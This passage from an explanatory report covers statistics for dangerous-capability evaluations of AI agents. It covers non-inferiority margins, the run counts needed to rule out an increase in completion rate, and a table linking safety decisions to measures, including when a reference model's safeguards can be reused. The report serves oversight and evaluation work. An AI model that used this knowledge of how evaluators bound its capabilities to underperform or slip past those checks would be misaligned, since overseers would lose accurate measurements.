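Clinical trials solve this problem with a *non-inferiority margin*. If a new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the standard one, its developers may not need to prove that it works better. They may only need to show that it isn't worse by more than a small margin, which they choose before the trial. They succeed if the confidence interval excludes any loss larger than that margin. A small trial fails if its interval is too wide to exclude such a loss, whereas an ordinary test for differences would have found no significant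 difference.

For dangerous capabilities, the direction is reversed, because the evaluator has to exclude an increase larger than the margin:

upper bound of (new completion rate − reference completion rate) < margin

Ten runs per agent are far too few to reliably exclude a 10-point increase in the completion rate. If each agent completed the task in one of its ten runs, the observed difference would be zero, but the upper bound on the difference would be about 22 percentage points. If both agents' true rate were 10%, an evaluator would need about 110 runs of each for an 80% chance of excluding a 10-point increase. A 20-point margin would require only about 28 runs of each, but it would allow the completion rate to triple from 10% to 30%.

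Evaluators should base the margin on the threat model, since a convenient number of runs doesn't justify accepting more risk. They should apply it to the completion rate rather than the win ratio, because the win ratio is about the same when completion rises from 2% to 3% as when it rises from 50% to 60%. If an evaluator applies a margin to a longer list of tiers, a loss on cost could cancel out a gain in completion.

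Even with a margin, two agents will look equivalent if a task is so hard that both always fail or so easy that both always succeed. In medicine, a trial has *assay sensitivity* if it can detect a difference when there is one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that the network can distinguish between some models, but it can't measure how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra didn't reach OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra did, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). So a tie between the two models on one network would have been a bad reason to reuse all of the older model's safety conclusions.

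### Matching the measure to the decision

Each row of this table assumes a single task with a stated budget. With several tasks, the evaluator should report the results for each before choosing weights.

| Decision question | Suitable measure | Error it risks | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do the harmful task often enough to matter? | Completion rate with a lower bound | Treating success in a simulation as success against a defended target | Number of runs, safeguards, defenses and any head start |
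| Can we rule the capability out? | Upper bound on the completion rate | Treating no successes as no ability | Refusals, attempts to get the best performance, and where runs stopped |
| Is the agent getting close? | Share of runs at each milestone, with a shift analysis | Raising an alarm over harmless early steps | Completion rate, and the milestone chosen in advance as a warning |
| Is the agent ahead of a reference? | Net benefit, with the win ratio | Being impressed by a lead over a weak reference, or reassured by a tie with a dangerous one | Both completion rates, ties, and wins and losses on each tier |
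| Can we reuse the reference agent's safeguards? | Upper bound on the increase in completion rate, compared with a margin | Choosing too wide a margin, or a task that can't separate the agents | The reference's own capability, and the total change since the first reference |
| Does the capability extend to many real targets? | Expert-supervised attempts on varied real systems | Generalizing from a few successes | Every target attempted, including the failures |
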